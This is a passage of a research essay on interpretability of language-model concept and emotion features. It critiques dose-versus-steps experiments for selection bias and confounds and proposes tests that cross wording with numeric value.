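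The features came from short stories about 171 emotions. Each feature is the average activation over one emotion's stories minus the average over all emotions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated this with Gemma 2 27B and found that word vectors already explain part of how the emotions are arranged. In the model's fixed table of token vectors, one axis correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the correlation rose to 0.72 in a later layer. For ratings of intensity, the correlation was 0.18 in the table and 0.67 later. The arrangement of the emotions is therefore weak evidence against the co-occurrence account, and the prompts with changing doses are more informative.

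Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, repeated the dose experiment with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They had 1,036 features, each the difference between the average activations for stories about a concept and stories about its opposite, such as honesty and deception. Their prompts contained these sentences:

| Sentence | Values of x |
|---|---|
| "I just took x mg of Tylenol and all my pain is gone!" | 1,000 to 9,000 |
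| "I just drank x ml of cough syrup and all my pain is gone!" | 100 to 900 |
| "I just took x mg of ibuprofen for my back pain." | 100 to 19,200 |
| "I just walked x steps and all my pain is gone!" | 1,000 to 9,000 |

In every prompt except the ibuprofen one, the user also says they feel great and asks for help getting or doing more. The prompt about steps is a control. It has the same numerals as the Tylenol prompt, but walking 9,000 steps is harmless.

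The researchers measured each feature at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. In all three models, the features they plotted rose with the dose of each drug and stayed near zero as the number of steps increased. They consider this a reproduction of the original Tylenol result.

The contrast looks stronger than it is because of how they chose the features. They scored each feature by averaging its change from the lowest to the highest dose over the three drugs and subtracting its change for steps, then plotted the two highest-scoring features in each model. This favours features that rise for drugs and stay flat for steps. Even if all 1,036 scores were independent noise, the highest would typically be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Each plot compares the best two of 1,036 features with a single random direction, which was not selected in this way. Choosing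 the features with two of the drugs and testing them on the third would avoid this problem.

### Why averaged word vectors cannot run this test

Static embeddings were a useful baseline for place names, but an average of word vectors can't respond to a dose as such. Let s be the sum of the vectors of the words that stay the same, v(x) the vector of the numeral, and n the number of words. The prompt's average vector is (s + v(x))/n. If a feature is a direction u, its reading changes between 1,000 and 9,000 by

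u · (v(9,000) − v(1,000)) / n

The words "Tylenol" and "steps" cancel out. The Tylenol prompt has 26 words and the step prompt has 24, so along any direction the change for steps is 26/24, or about 1.08, times the change for Tylenol. The average therefore cannot rise for one and stay flat for the other.

Its failure is therefore built in, and shows only that the response depends on the combination of numeral and drug, not that a model understands doses. A model could learn such a combination from co-occurrence. For example, "9,000 mg" may appear mostly in text about overdoses, and "1,000 mg" in text about ordinary treatment. The step prompt controls for the words that occur with the numeral, but not for those that occur with the whole phrase.

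Plausibility is another confound. Drinking 900 ml of cough syrup is dangerous but also very unusual to report, so a feature for surprising statements would also rise with the dose. Walking 9,000 steps is neither dangerous nor unusual, so comparing it with the cough syrup does not separate danger from surprise. Testing a harmless but absurd quantity, such as 900,000 steps in a day, would help to separate them.

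The features may also partly reflect vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the stories could separate most concepts from their opposites almost perfectly. For ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns and recomputed the features. Eight of the ten features hardly changed direction, so those eight do not depend on a few distinctive words, although they could still depend on many less distinctive ones.

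### Crossing wording and value

These experiments suggest a general test that varies the value while keeping the words fixed, and varies the words while keeping the value fixed. An invented example with doses in milligrams and grams shows why both parts are necessary. One feature follows the logarithm of the numeral, and the other follows the logarithm of the dose in milligrams.

| Amount in the prompt | Feature for the numeral | Feature for the dose |
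|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 9,000 mg | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 1 g | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 9 g | 0.95 | 3.95 |

When all the doses are in milligrams, the two features give identical readings. Adding doses in grams distinguishes them, because 9 g is a larger dose than 1,000 mg but is written with a much smaller number. Over all four prompts, the dose explains 100% of the variance of the second feature and only 9% of the variance of the first.

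More generally, the reading for value v in wording w splits into four parts:

r(v, w) = m + a(v) + b(w) + c(v, w)

Here m is the overall mean, a(v) is the effect of the value, b(w) is the effect of the wording, and c(v, w) is the effect of the particular combination of value and wording. If a feature depends only on the value, b and c are zero. The feature for the numeral has a large b, since its reading falls by 3 whenever grams replace milligrams. A feature for phrases typical of overdose reports would probably have a large c, because "9,000 mg" and "9 g" may not be equally common in such reports.

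The rewrapped prose meets both conditions for character counts, and the lists of fruit and animals nearly meet them for item counts. The dose prompts meet only the first condition, because each drug appears with a single unit.

Language models do not always treat a quantity the same way when it is written differently. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) gave models sets of equivalent questions, such as ones with a volume written as 3/4 L or 0.75 L, or a number in digits or words. The models answered at least 97% of the questions correctly in their standard form, but gave the same answer across a whole set in only 85 to 98% of cases. The number neurons that Wu and colleagues tested with digits and words were also only partly consistent between the two formats. Models also have trouble comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, which is another reason to expect that "9 g" and "9,000 mg" will not always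 have the same effect.

The test prompts should also vary the value independently of other quantities that usually rise with it, such as the number of separators or the strangeness of the statement. An intervention can then test whether the model uses the encoded value. For doses, a researcher could take the part of the activation that seems to carry the amount from a prompt with "9 g", put it into one with "1,000 mg", and check whether the model replies as it would to someone who had taken 9,000 mg.
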